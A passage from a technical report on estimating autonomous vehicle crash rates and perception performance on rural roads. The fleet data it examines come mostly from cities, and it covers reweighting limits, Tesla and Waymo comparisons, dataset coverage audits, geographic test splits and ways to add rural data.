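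Waymo employees wrote all of the crash comparisons and benchmarks described so far except Goodall's and the IIHS analysis. The IIHS researchers made their own judgements about each crash but relied on Waymo's published mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff and others to write guidelines for this kind of research. Anyone can download Waymo's crash list, mileage by cell and benchmark data, so outsiders can check much of the company's work.

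### Why reweighting cannot produce a rural rate

The dynamic benchmark method reweights human driving to match the fleet's, which is possible because people have already driven almost everywhere a robotaxi goes. To support a claim about rural safety, researchers would have to do the reverse and reweight the fleet's driving to match human driving in rural areas or nationwide.

That calculation depends on the overlap condition: every kind of driving in the target population must also occur in the data being reweighted. Importance weighting counts each mile in proportion to how much commoner its kind is in the target than in the data:

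weight = share of target driving ÷ share of driving in the data

Rural roads carry 31% of US travel. If they make up 0% of a fleet's miles, their weight is 0.31 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The fleet's rural crash rate is also undefined, because it is zero crashes divided by zero miles.

In the three-area county, suppose the ADS had 42 of its 50 crashes downtown and eight in the suburbs. Its rates there are 7 and 2 per million miles. On the same mix of roads that people use, its overall rate would be:

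(0.2 × 7) + (0.7 × 2) + (0.1 × farmland rate) = 2.8 + (0.1 × farmland rate)

The ADS beats the human rate of 4.5 only if its farmland rate is below 17, and the fleet's crash record fits any farmland rate equally well. Another billion city miles would reduce the uncertainty in the downtown and suburban rates but not in the farmland rate.

A very small amount of rural driving meets the condition but gives an unstable estimate. Suppose 10,000 of a fleet's 50 million miles are rural. One crash in those miles would mean a rural rate of 100 per million miles and add 31 per million to the fleet's estimated national rate. If the fleet happened to have no rural crashes, the estimate would include no rural risk.

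Broad categories can also hide a lack of overlap. "Surface streets" includes both a 25 mph street in San Francisco and a 55 mph two-lane highway in Arkansas. Waymo has more than 271 million miles in this category, so an analyst relying only on that label might wrongly conclude that the fleet's data covered both kinds of road.

### Extrapolating by type of crash

Without rural miles, a rural estimate has to rest on an assumption about how the ADS would perform there. One option is to assume that it would prevent the same proportion of each type of crash as it does in cities:

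estimated rural ADS rate = sum over crash types of (human rural rate × ADS-to-human ratio in cities)

Waymo reports two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected at the human rate, a ratio of about 0.03. If that ratio held on rural roads, an ADS would prevent about 97% of single-vehicle injury crashes there.

Whether that prediction is reasonable depends on why the city ratio is so low. An ADS does not drink or fall asleep, on rural roads or city streets. Alcohol-related crashes account for 0.47 of the 1.56 rural deaths per 100 million miles. If an ADS avoided all of these crashes and otherwise matched human drivers, its rural death rate would be 1.09. This is optimistic because the drunk driver is sometimes in the other vehicle. New kinds of failure that caused 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles would cancel the benefit.

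The low ratio may also reflect how well the cars follow mapped streets with kerbs and lighting at moderate speeds, and that ability is much harder to extrapolate to an unlit bend with a gravel edge. Extrapolation is easiest to defend where the cause of the crash, the speed and the distance at which the sensors must detect a hazard are similar on both roads. A rural interstate resembles an urban freeway in most of these respects, because both have ramps instead of junctions and separate opposing traffic. A good record on urban freeways would therefore be relevant to rural interstates, although animals and unlit stretches would still need separate evidence, and most rural deaths happen on other roads.

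The city data must also contain enough crashes of the relevant type. Teoh and colleagues found only three head-on crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. The rate was 55% below the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 86% below to 38% above. Waymo's more recent data include nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, and the company does not mark the difference as statistically significant. These counts are too small to support a claim about rural roads, where vehicles crossing the centreline are a major concern.

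Performance in minor crashes also may not predict performance in severe ones, as Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues warn. They found that single-vehicle crashes, opposite-direction crashes, and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of all police-reported crashes. A fleet could avoid most low-speed crashes, and its risk of a fatal collision at 55 mph would still be unknown.

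An analyst could also extrapolate by type of place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses data on roads, residents and fatal crashes in 5,239 map cells across seven cities, and ADS crash records from four of those cities. Such data might help an insurer estimate the risk in a new city with similar streets, but they offer little basis for estimating the risk on farm roads.

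### Driver assistance and motorway miles

Crash rates for driver assistance can be misleading for a related reason. Drivers use these systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the comparison group drives on all roads.

Tesla reported that cars using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Goodall (2023) adjusted this comparison for road type in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. In data from 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. A large US study that recorded everyday driving found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

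If the freeway crash rate is 1, the expected rates from road mix alone are:

Autopilot: (0.93 × 1) + (0.07 × 2.01) = 1.07

Manual driving: (0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 2.01) = 1.71

Road mix would make Autopilot's crash rate 37% lower even if Autopilot had no effect on safety. Adjusting for road mix reduces the 43% advantage to about 9%, close to the 10% that Goodall calculated. The adjustment is still rough for rural driving because it counts a 55 mph two-lane highway as a freeway. It also uses Tesla's original figures, and the company revised its past reports in January 2022, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023).

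Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets, but drivers still use it mostly on highways. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. According to Electrek, Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which makes the system's rate 88% lower.

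Road mix probably explains only a small part of this difference. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, drivers covered nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, more than 700 million of them off highways, so highways made up roughly 65% of the total. If freeways account for 28% of ordinary drivers' mileage and Goodall's crash ratio applies, road mix alone would make the system's crash rate about 22% lower. After adjusting for that, a difference of about 84% remains. But the comparison has other mismatches. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the US average Tesla uses describes much older cars, and he rejects the company's headline claims.

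Tesla also publishes a fairer comparison, with its own cars driven manually with active safety features on. When the system was in use, major collisions were 69% less frequent on arterials, 50% less frequent on urban collectors and 40% less frequent on local access roads. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or driving difficulty, any of which could affect when drivers switch the system on. The road categories do not separate rural from urban roads, so Tesla's customers may have driven many rural miles that the published results do not identify.

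The published European counts are detailed enough to correct for road mix. EVWire reports 12 collisions over 102.1 million km driven with the system and 627 over 1,295.7 million km in manually driven Teslas, so the system's rate was 4.1 times lower.

| Road type | Collisions with the system | Distance with the system | Manual collisions | Manual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km |
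| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km |

Highways account for 64% of the distance driven with the system but only 45% of the distance driven manually. If the system had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its collision rate would be 3.1 times lower than the manual rate, instead of 4.1 times lower. This result is based on only 12 collisions, three of them on highways, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

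### Matched crashes from California

Some researchers match individual crashes instead of comparing rates. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) pairs automated-vehicle crashes with crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions, using data mainly from California. California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes since 2014. Even in the national reports that IIHS used, 67% of the 736 crashes happened in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

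Matching helps separate the effects of conditions such as weather and light, but it does not provide the missing mileage data. If 10% of automated crashes and 5% of human crashes happen at dusk, automated vehicles may be worse at dusk, or they may do twice as large a share of their driving then as humans do. Matching also cannot work for types of road where no automated vehicle has crashed. If there were no automated crashes on rural California roads, a researcher could add thousands of human crashes from those roads and still have nothing to match them with.

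## How can a rural gap in the data be detected?

An auditor can check whether a dataset has too little rural driving by comparing the roads in its recordings with the roads where the system will operate, then looking at test results separately for each kind of road. This works for gaps that someone has already labelled, such as a shortage of unlit roads. Auditors can use other methods to search for unlabelled gaps, but these give weaker evidence.

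### Defining the target

The target is the set of roads in the ODD, weighted by how much driving the developer expects on each, which is a forecast until the service opens. Weighting by road length instead would require more than twice as much rural data in the US, because rural roads are long but carry little traffic. *Distance between Road Networks* (2026) uses traffic weights to compare whole road networks, and an auditor could weight a dataset's target the same way.

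Some teams choose recording sites by type instead. Gadd and Martini, in *Sufficiency of training*, describe driving one vehicle in five parts of Britain that differ in appearance, traffic and difficulty. The sites include central London, the Oxford ring road, gravel tracks in the Scottish Highlands and the New Forest, where horses and cattle roam. Choosing sites this way ensures that each type of place appears in the data, but without traffic weights it does not show whether the proportions are right.

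### Matching recordings to a map

The simplest audit is to list the places where companies test automated vehicles. Kettering University's *Kettering Students' Published Research Identifies Gaps in Autonomous Vehicle Testing* describes a study of 33 US cities that had begun or committed to this testing in 2019. None counted as rural by population density, and urban places still dominated after the researchers added six cities from 2025. But a list of cities doesn't show how far the cars drove beyond the city limits, and measuring that requires the GPS track of each recording.

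*Towards Safer Cities* used GPS tracks to plan a dataset for trucks. The study took the tracks from nuScenes and from TruckScenes, which a truck recorded in Bavaria, and looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. It extracted features such as road type and width for these roads and for 19,981 road segments within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany. The Darmstadt area had 33 roundabouts open to trucks, compared with four in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes. The first search had returned 66 segments because volunteers often draw one roundabout in several pieces, so the team merged the pieces before counting.

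The team kept the radius small partly to leave out rural roads. An auditor could follow the same steps for a rural county and tabulate hours and distance by road class, surface, lighting, speed limit and region. The time and position of a recording show whether it was dark, and map tags may show whether the road had street lights.

*Paved or unpaved?* (2024) notes that OpenStreetMap omits some roads and that its coverage varies from place to place. GPS error can also assign a recording to the wrong road, for example a farm track beside a highway. Matching the whole path instead of each point separately makes this less likely. Many roads also lack tags. In Darmstadt, the researchers could compare the widths of intersecting roads only where the map gave a width for both. An auditor should report "surface unknown" as a separate category rather than assume that untagged roads are paved.

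Some datasets include no locations that can be matched to a map. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists removing identifying details as a normal step in dataset design, to comply with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. The need may be greatest in rural areas, where a track that starts at the same isolated farmhouse every morning identifies a household. A publisher can match the tracks to a map before deleting them and release only the rural and urban totals.

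### Comparing the two distributions

Total variation distance measures how far a dataset's mix of roads is from the target mix:

distance = ½ × sum over strata of |share in target − share in dataset|

It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no strata in common. It equals the share of the dataset that would have to move to other strata to match the target. The table compares two made-up datasets with a made-up target.

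| Kind of road | Target | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 69% | 95% | 69% |
| Rural interstate | 8% | 4% | 31% |
| Other rural | 23% | 1% | 0% |
| Distance from target | | 0.26 | 0.23 |

If the auditor had used only the categories "urban" and "rural", the distance would still be 0.26 for dataset A but would be zero for dataset B, whose rural driving is all on interstates.

Finer categories soon become too numerous to fill. Six road classes, two surfaces, three lighting conditions, four speed bands and ten regions make 1,440 combinations. A dataset of 1,000 clips would leave at least 440 of these empty, although some, such as unpaved motorways, do not exist. Separate tables for each feature avoid this problem but can hide missing combinations. A dataset could match the target's 31% share of rural driving and its share of night driving without containing a single rural road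 at night.

Abbaspour and colleagues mention two other measures, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the dataset is infinite if the dataset lacks even one stratum found in the target. It is therefore a strict check for missing roads, but it cannot rank two datasets that both lack some. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite.

None of these measures accounts for danger. If unpaved roads make up 2% of the target and 0% of the dataset, their absence adds only 0.01 directly to the total variation distance, however often people die on them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) weights each poorly covered stratum by the consequences of failure, and an auditor could use death rates as the weights.

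A table compares only the features in it, whereas a classifier can compare the images themselves. The auditor collects equal numbers of images from the dataset and from target roads, trains a model to tell which source each image came from, and tests it on images from other drives. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The highest accuracy any classifier could reach is

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance between the two sets of images

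An accuracy of 70% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. The difference may be unrelated to roads, because the classifier could be recognising a camera lens or the car's bonnet. Using the same cameras for both sets reduces this risk, and looking at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target can reveal the problem.

The classifier needs recordings from the target roads, which a developer with a rural gap may not have. Pal and colleagues point out that such tests can also miss differences when the data include too few examples of rare situations. If neither sample includes cattle on the road, the classifier cannot reveal that gap.

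### Reporting results by stratum

Suppose a test set has 950 urban scenes and 50 rural ones, and a model fails on 19 of the urban scenes (2%) and five of the rural ones (10%). Its average failure rate depends on the mix, as with any rate that combines strata:

Test set, 5% rural: (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 2.4%

Driving that is 31% rural: (0.69 × 2%) + (0.31 × 10%) = 4.48%

The model would fail almost twice as often on the driving mix as its test average suggests. Readers cannot work this out if the developer publishes only the 2.4%.

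Each rate also needs a confidence interval. Pal and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For a failure rate p in n scenes, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Scenes tested | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 950 urban | 19 (2%) | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 50 rural | 5 (10%) | 4.3% to 21.4% |
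| 500 rural | 50 (10%) | 7.7% to 12.9% |

With 50 rural scenes, uncertainty in the rural rate alone means the failure rate on the driving mix could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 8.0%. With 500 rural scenes, the interval for the rural rate would be less than a third as wide.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. If all 50 came from two drives on the same road, one faded stop sign could cause several of the failures, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula suggests. An auditor who calculates 95% intervals for 100 strata should expect about five of them to miss the true rate, so a single stratum with an alarming result needs a second test.

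### Testing on places the model has not seen

Test results can also mislead when the training and test recordings come from the same places. The clearest evidence comes from online mapping, in which a model uses live sensor data to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car. Online mapping research has mostly used nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Neither dataset splits a single drive between the training and test sets, but drives in different sets covered the same streets.

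*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reported that over 80% of the evaluation samples in nuScenes, and over 40% in Argoverse 2, were less than 5 metres from a training sample. The researchers then divided the data by location and retrained several models. The table shows the mAP of one, MapTRv2. Here mAP counts a predicted line as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true line, using limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

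| Dataset | Overlapping places | Separate places, same cities | Separate cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.727 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.653 | 0.552 | 0.455 |

The training sets for the split within the same cities were about as large as the original ones, so a shortage of training samples does not explain the drop. The models had partly memorised the streets. One model trained on the original nuScenes split correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image. Using four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised the score by up to 0.249 on the original split but by no more than 0.007 on separate places.

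The choice of split can also change the measured gap between two methods. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) compares MapTRv2 with a newer method that infers lanes from the paths of earlier vehicles. The newer method scored 5.8% higher on the original nuScenes split and 46.2% higher on a split with separate training and test locations.

Mapping researchers now know about this problem, and many have changed their tests. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the geographically separate split by default for both datasets. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images to the car's own sensors, reports a score of 0.844 on the original nuScenes split and 0.547 on a geographically separate one. *ReSMap* (2026) also gives results for both kinds of split and warns that the original may overestimate performance in new places. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*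 (2026) introduces the KITScenes dataset, which goes further. Its training, validation and test areas do not overlap, and its test maps are withheld so that nobody can train on them.

A split needs to define how far apart training and test samples must be to count as separate. The split in *MapLightning* leaves 0.9% of nuScenes samples within 5 metres of a training sample. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) uses a regional split with an 11% overlap, measured within 30 metres. A camera's range is much longer than 5 metres, so samples 20 metres apart can show the same junction.

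Overlap matters less for moving objects, since a parked car recorded on one drive has usually gone by the next. *MapLightning* keeps the original split for detecting them. Traffic signs stay in place, as road edges do, so a sign detector needs the same precautions as a mapping model.

All of these nuScenes and Argoverse 2 results come from city streets, so they do not measure how well a model transfers to the countryside. A developer could measure this by holding out whole rural counties from training. Random splits are especially risky for rural data if a team has driven the same few roads many times. The same roads will then be in both the training and test sets, and a high rural score may show only that the model has learned those roads.

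### Finding weak subsets automatically

Reporting results by stratum reveals a gap only if someone has chosen the right strata. Slice discovery instead searches test results for groups of examples on which a model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that such a group's average error exceed the overall average by a chosen margin, and that its members resemble each other enough for a person to interpret what they share.

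If each image has tags, an algorithm can search through combinations such as "unpaved, dusk, oncoming vehicle" and rank them by error rate and number of images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) generates the tags automatically and corrects for mistakes in them. Without this correction, wrong tags can make a weakness look smaller than it is. For example, if 80% of the images tagged "unpaved" really show unpaved roads, and the model fails on 12% of unpaved scenes and 2% of paved ones, the tagged group has a failure rate of (0.8 × 12%) + (0.2 × 2%) = 10%. An auditor who knows the tagger's precision and the paved failure rate can reverse the calculation to recover the 12%.

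If images have no tags, a program can group them by visual similarity and look for groups with many errors. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that many such methods compare whole images, which suits image classifiers but not object detectors. For example, a calf that a detector misses may occupy a tiny part of an image that otherwise looks like hundreds the detector handled correctly.

A group of images discovered by an algorithm can also mislead. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on such a group often do no worse than usual on the full concept it seems to represent. For example, an algorithm might pick out 30 gravel-road images with many failures, even though the model's failure rate across all 500 gravel-road images is normal. The auditor should treat the discovery as a hypothesis and check it on a fresh and complete set of gravel-road images.

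People may still have to identify the cause of the errors. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), statistical tests pick out scenes with errors that known conditions do not explain, and experts look for a new condition that explains them. However, slice discovery cannot find a weakness on rural roads if the test set has no rural scenes.

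### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual each new input is compared with the training data. A simple version uses the model's confidence in its top answer, while others measure how far the model's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. A developer could set a threshold that 5% of city frames not used in training exceed, then record a rural route. If 40% of the rural frames exceed the threshold, the route probably contains much that the training data lack.

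The score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how often the system fails. A red barn may get a high score and cause no trouble, and a gravel edge that resembles a pavement may mislead the planner despite its low score. Pal and colleagues add that even when a system flags few inputs as unusual, it can have very few training examples for many valid but rare situations.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

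Good–Turing estimation uses the situations that appear only once in a sample to estimate how often new ones will occur. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it grew out of work by Good and Turing on breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The formula is

estimated chance that the next scene is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of scenes

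Suppose a team records 1,000 randomly chosen rural scenes and sorts them into types, such as "tractor ahead on a hill". If 40 types appear exactly once, an estimated 4% of future scenes (40 ÷ 1,000) would be of a type the team has not seen. This is because each of those 40 scenes would have been new if it had come last, and in a random sample any scene is equally likely to come last.

The estimate depends on how finely the team divides the types. If it separates day from night, a type that appeared twice may become two types that appear once each. If the number of types that appear once rises to 90, the estimate becomes 9%, although the roads are the same. When Pal and colleagues divided 14 activities in wearable motion sensor data by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, they got 78 types, and a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. They have not tested the method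 on driving.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of driving in the sample. An estimate based on city recordings predicts how often new situations will occur in that city, and one based on clips that engineers selected for their difficulty predicts little about ordinary driving. The estimate also does not identify the missing situations. The 4% could consist of 40 situations that each make up 0.1% of driving, or 4,000 that each make up 0.001%.

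A developer can apply the same idea to failures and keep testing until new kinds of failure become rare enough. But if the team recalculates an ordinary confidence bound after every drive and stops as soon as the bound is low enough, it will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The method was tested on synthetic data and records of AI coding agents. Applying it to rural driving would require independently sampled drives and a reliable way to recognise a new kind of failure.

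### What dataset standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, lists properties that a dataset should have, including completeness, independence and representativeness. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give driving examples for completeness and independence. Completeness means that the data cover the ODD, so a dataset without night images is incomplete if the system will operate at night. Independence means that information does not leak between the training and test sets. Leakage occurs, for example, when a developer puts consecutive frames of one video in both sets or records both on the same city streets.

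Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning each property into a measurable requirement that a developer can trace back to the ODD. For a system that will drive on unlit two-lane roads, a requirement might be at least 2,000 km of night recordings on these roads, spread over 20 counties, with five counties reserved for testing. These numbers are only an illustration, and meeting them would not show how often the system would crash. A developer whose ODD excludes rural roads could satisfy the completeness property with no rural data.

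## Can more rural recordings or reweighting correct the gap?

Reweighting can correct the proportions of a dataset but cannot add anything that is missing from it. A developer with 200 rural images still has 200 after weighting them, and if none of them shows a calf, the model cannot learn what a calf looks like. New recordings can fill such gaps, especially if they come from many roads, but they cost more than reweighting, so developers have reason to start with the data they already have.

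### Giving rural images more weight

Developers can apply the importance weighting described earlier to images. Each image's weight is its road type's share of the target divided by that type's share of the dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 200 (2%) are rural, and the target is the 31% rural share of US travel. Each rural image gets a weight of 15.5 (0.31 ÷ 0.02) and each urban image a weight of 0.70 (0.69 ÷ 0.98). With these weights, training reduces an average error in which the rural average counts for 31% instead of 2%. In testing, the same weights turn the test average into an estimate for the target mix of rural and urban travel.

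The drawback is a loss of precision, because a few heavily weighted images dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,900, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,890. The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 1,890 images, if results vary equally on both kinds of road. Another 10,000 urban images would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,980, while another 800 rural images would raise it to about 6,900.

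The rural estimate is still based on 200 images. Reweighting gives them all the same weight, so it does not change their average. If the model fails on 20 of them, the 95% interval for its rural failure rate is 6.6% to 14.9%, with or without reweighting.

Weighting works best when the dataset contains the objects found on rural roads but in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example, a model that kept the city proportions gave a blurred shape a 6% chance of being a tractor, when the correct rural figure was 60%. The developer can fix this without retraining by multiplying the tractor probability by 20 (20% rural share ÷ 1% city share) and the truck probability by 0.81 (80% ÷ 99%), then rescaling them to add up to 1. This only works if the original probabilities are accurate and tractors look the same in both places.

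Reweighting may do little for a large model that already fits its training images almost perfectly. Its error on the 200 rural images is close to zero, and remains close to zero when multiplied by 15.5. The model could still fail on a rural road it has not seen.

### Oversampling and training for the worst group

With oversampling, the developer shows the model rural images more often instead of giving their errors more weight. To reach a 31% rural share, each rural image has to appear 22 times as often as each urban one. In a training run with a million image views, each rural image would appear 1,550 times and each urban image about 70 times, instead of 100 times each.

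The model may therefore memorise those 200 scenes. Cropping the images or changing their brightness makes the repeats less alike but adds no new roads. Urban scenes also get 30% fewer views, which may not matter for ordinary traffic but could hurt performance on rare urban scenes that the model was still learning.

Group-robust training goes further and minimises the error of whichever group the model handles worst:

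quantity to minimise = the larger of (average urban error, average rural error)

During training, the algorithm repeatedly measures the error for each group and raises the weight of the group with the higher error. The table uses made-up failure rates to show how the result could differ from that of ordinary training.

| Training method | Urban failures | Rural failures | Failures on a 31% rural mix |
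|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 10% | 4.48% |
| Group-robust | 4% | 6% | 4.62% |

The group-robust model is better on rural roads but fails slightly more often overall, because its urban failure rate has doubled. If a rural failure is three times as likely to kill someone as an urban failure, the group-robust model would still be expected to cause about 22% fewer deaths than the other model.

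The method depends on how the developer defines the groups. If all rural roads form one group, good results on interstates can hide failures on gravel. A model that has memorised its few rural training images will also appear to perform well on rural roads, so the developer needs to test it on rural images kept out of training.

### Self-training on unlabelled recordings

Recording a rural road takes less work than labelling every image from it. *R2S100K* (Butt, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators took about an hour to label each Cityscapes image. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 43 years to label 86,000 images. Self-training avoids most of this work by using one model, the teacher, to label images for training another, the student.

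The R2S100K dataset contains 100,000 images from more than 1,000 km of roads in Pakistan, including motorways, city streets and rural and hilly areas of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Annotators outlined 14 classes of road region, such as asphalt, gravel, mud and puddles, in about 14,000 of the images and left the rest unlabeled.

Butt and colleagues used a neural network to group images with similar road surfaces and conditions, then took equal numbers from each group to make a balanced set of 3,000 images. They trained a teacher model on these images and their human labels. They used the teacher to label more images, then trained a student model on both sets. The table gives their scores as mean intersection over union, the overlap measure described earlier, averaged over classes and shown out of 100.

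| Training images | Random selection | Balanced selection |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 3,000 human-labelled | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Student, plus 2,000 teacher-labelled | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Student, plus 4,000 teacher-labelled | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| Student, plus 8,000 teacher-labelled | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Student, plus 16,000 teacher-labelled | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Student, plus 32,000 teacher-labelled | 62.3 | 67.4 |

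With random selection, the score peaked at 8,000 teacher-labelled images. Butt and colleagues attribute the later decline to redundant images skewed towards the most common surfaces. With balanced selection, the score kept rising, but the first 4,000 images added 3.0 points and the next 28,000 added only 1.6.

Using more than 3,000 human-labelled images did not help either. Eight models trained on random sets of 1,000 to 9,000 labelled images all scored highest with 3,000. The researchers attributed this to similar road surfaces across the larger sets.

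The benefit of balanced selection is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, a model of the same type as the teacher scores 58.0 on 3,000 randomly chosen images, which would reduce the gain from 6.7 points to 4.8. Adding balanced selection to five other training methods raised R2S100K scores by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. The paper also gives no separate score for rural roads, so some or all of the improvement could have come from city streets and motorways.

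Self-training can also spread the teacher's mistakes. If a city-trained teacher consistently labels a soft verge as road, the student will learn the same error from thousands of images. Discarding low-confidence labels removes some mistakes, but not those the teacher makes with high confidence.

### Domain adaptation and satellite images

In domain adaptation, a model trains on both labelled city images and unlabelled rural ones. A common version adds a second network, which uses the model's internal features to classify each image as urban or rural. The training process adjusts the model to make this classification harder. If this works, a pedestrian on a pavement and one on a verge will have similar features, and what the model learned from city labels will apply to both.

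Matching city and rural features too closely can cause errors when the mix of objects differs. Suppose a dataset contains only tractors and trucks, and tractors make up 1% of them in the city and 20% on rural roads. The two sets of features can match completely only if about 19 of every 20 rural tractors have the features of city trucks. Estimating the rural proportions first and weighting the city images to match them reduces this problem.

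Training on satellite images balanced between urban and rural areas can make a model's performance more even across regions. Liu, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *GAIR*, trained a model on a million street-view images from 688 cities, each paired with its location and a satellite image. They then continued training on 200,000 of these balanced satellite images. A measure of how unevenly the model performed across regions fell significantly, while accuracy barely changed. For example, the model's score for mapping burn scars rose from 83.3 to 83.8, and its score for estimating forest cover fell from 0.86 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

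These are geospatial tasks, not driving. The extra training also left out the part of the model that processes street-view images, which is the part most like a car's camera software, because no such images were available for the added rural areas. Each pixel in the satellite images is 10 metres wide, which is wider than the 6.7-metre gravel road in the earlier example, so it cannot show the road's edge.

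### Choosing what to label or record

Active selection, also called active learning, directs labelling to the images most likely to improve the model. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set and runs it on unlabelled recordings. Annotators then label the images on which the model is least certain, or those that differ most from the images already labelled, and the developer retrains the model. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) explains that a fleet gathering data in one region records many similar scenes, so labelling them all wastes effort.

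Selecting images by the model's uncertainty can miss objects that the model mislabels with high confidence, such as a combine harvester labeled as a truck. Choosing some images for variety helps. The developer still needs a separate random sample for testing, because a test set of difficult images would exaggerate the failure rate.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much targeted data can help in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They sorted two million short recordings of human driving into 23 scenario types. They then picked two types on which their model did badly, both of which appear from their names to involve side roads, and increased the number of those recordings while keeping the total the same. Doubling the number improved the model's planned path by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it improved the path by 22.8% to 32.9%.

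In the same study, average path error across all scenarios was proportional to the number of recordings raised to the power −0.188. By that formula, doubling the dataset would reduce the error by about 12%, and quadrupling it by 23%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings therefore helped the two weak scenarios about as much as millions of unselected ones would help the average across all scenarios.

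This result supports collecting targeted rural data, but the reported gains cover only the two chosen scenarios, and the others had slightly fewer training examples. The result is also limited by its measure, which was the distance between the model's planned path and the one a person had driven. When Zheng and colleagues let models drive in a simulator, more data improved results less predictably, and safety gains slowed after an early rise.

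### Planned collection in the SAX project

Developers can also choose contrasting places before they start recording. In *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020) planned to record country lanes, mud paths and off-road tracks because other groups had already released many urban datasets. The team later drove in the five parts of Britain described earlier, including London, the New Forest and the Ardverikie Estate in the Scottish Highlands.

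Using the same vehicle at every site makes the recordings easier to compare. Gadd and Martini also matched the labels to the place, outlining the driving surface on the off-road estates and drawing boxes around road users in London. Some labels appear at several sites, so a model can learn, for example, what tarmac looks like in both London and the Highlands.

A site that differs from the others can still contain little variety of its own. *OORD* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) presents 154 km of driving from the Ardverikie Estate, recorded in 11 drives over five days in November 2021. The drives repeat four routes with a combined length of about 60 km. Some were in snow and one was in total darkness, which makes them useful for testing whether radar can recognise a place. They would be much less useful for learning what different road edges look like, and the release contains no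 camera images.

### More frames or more routes?

Frames from the same route resemble each other, so each new frame adds less information than one from a new road. For an average over equally sized routes, a standard formula is

effective number of frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per route − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between frames from the same route is 0 if they are no more alike than frames from different routes, and 1 if they all give the same result. Suppose it is 0.1. A team that records 1,000 frames on each of 10 routes has 10,000 frames, equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and recording more frames on those routes could never raise that number above 100. A team that records 20 frames on each of 100 routes has 2,000 frames, equivalent to about 690 independent ones.

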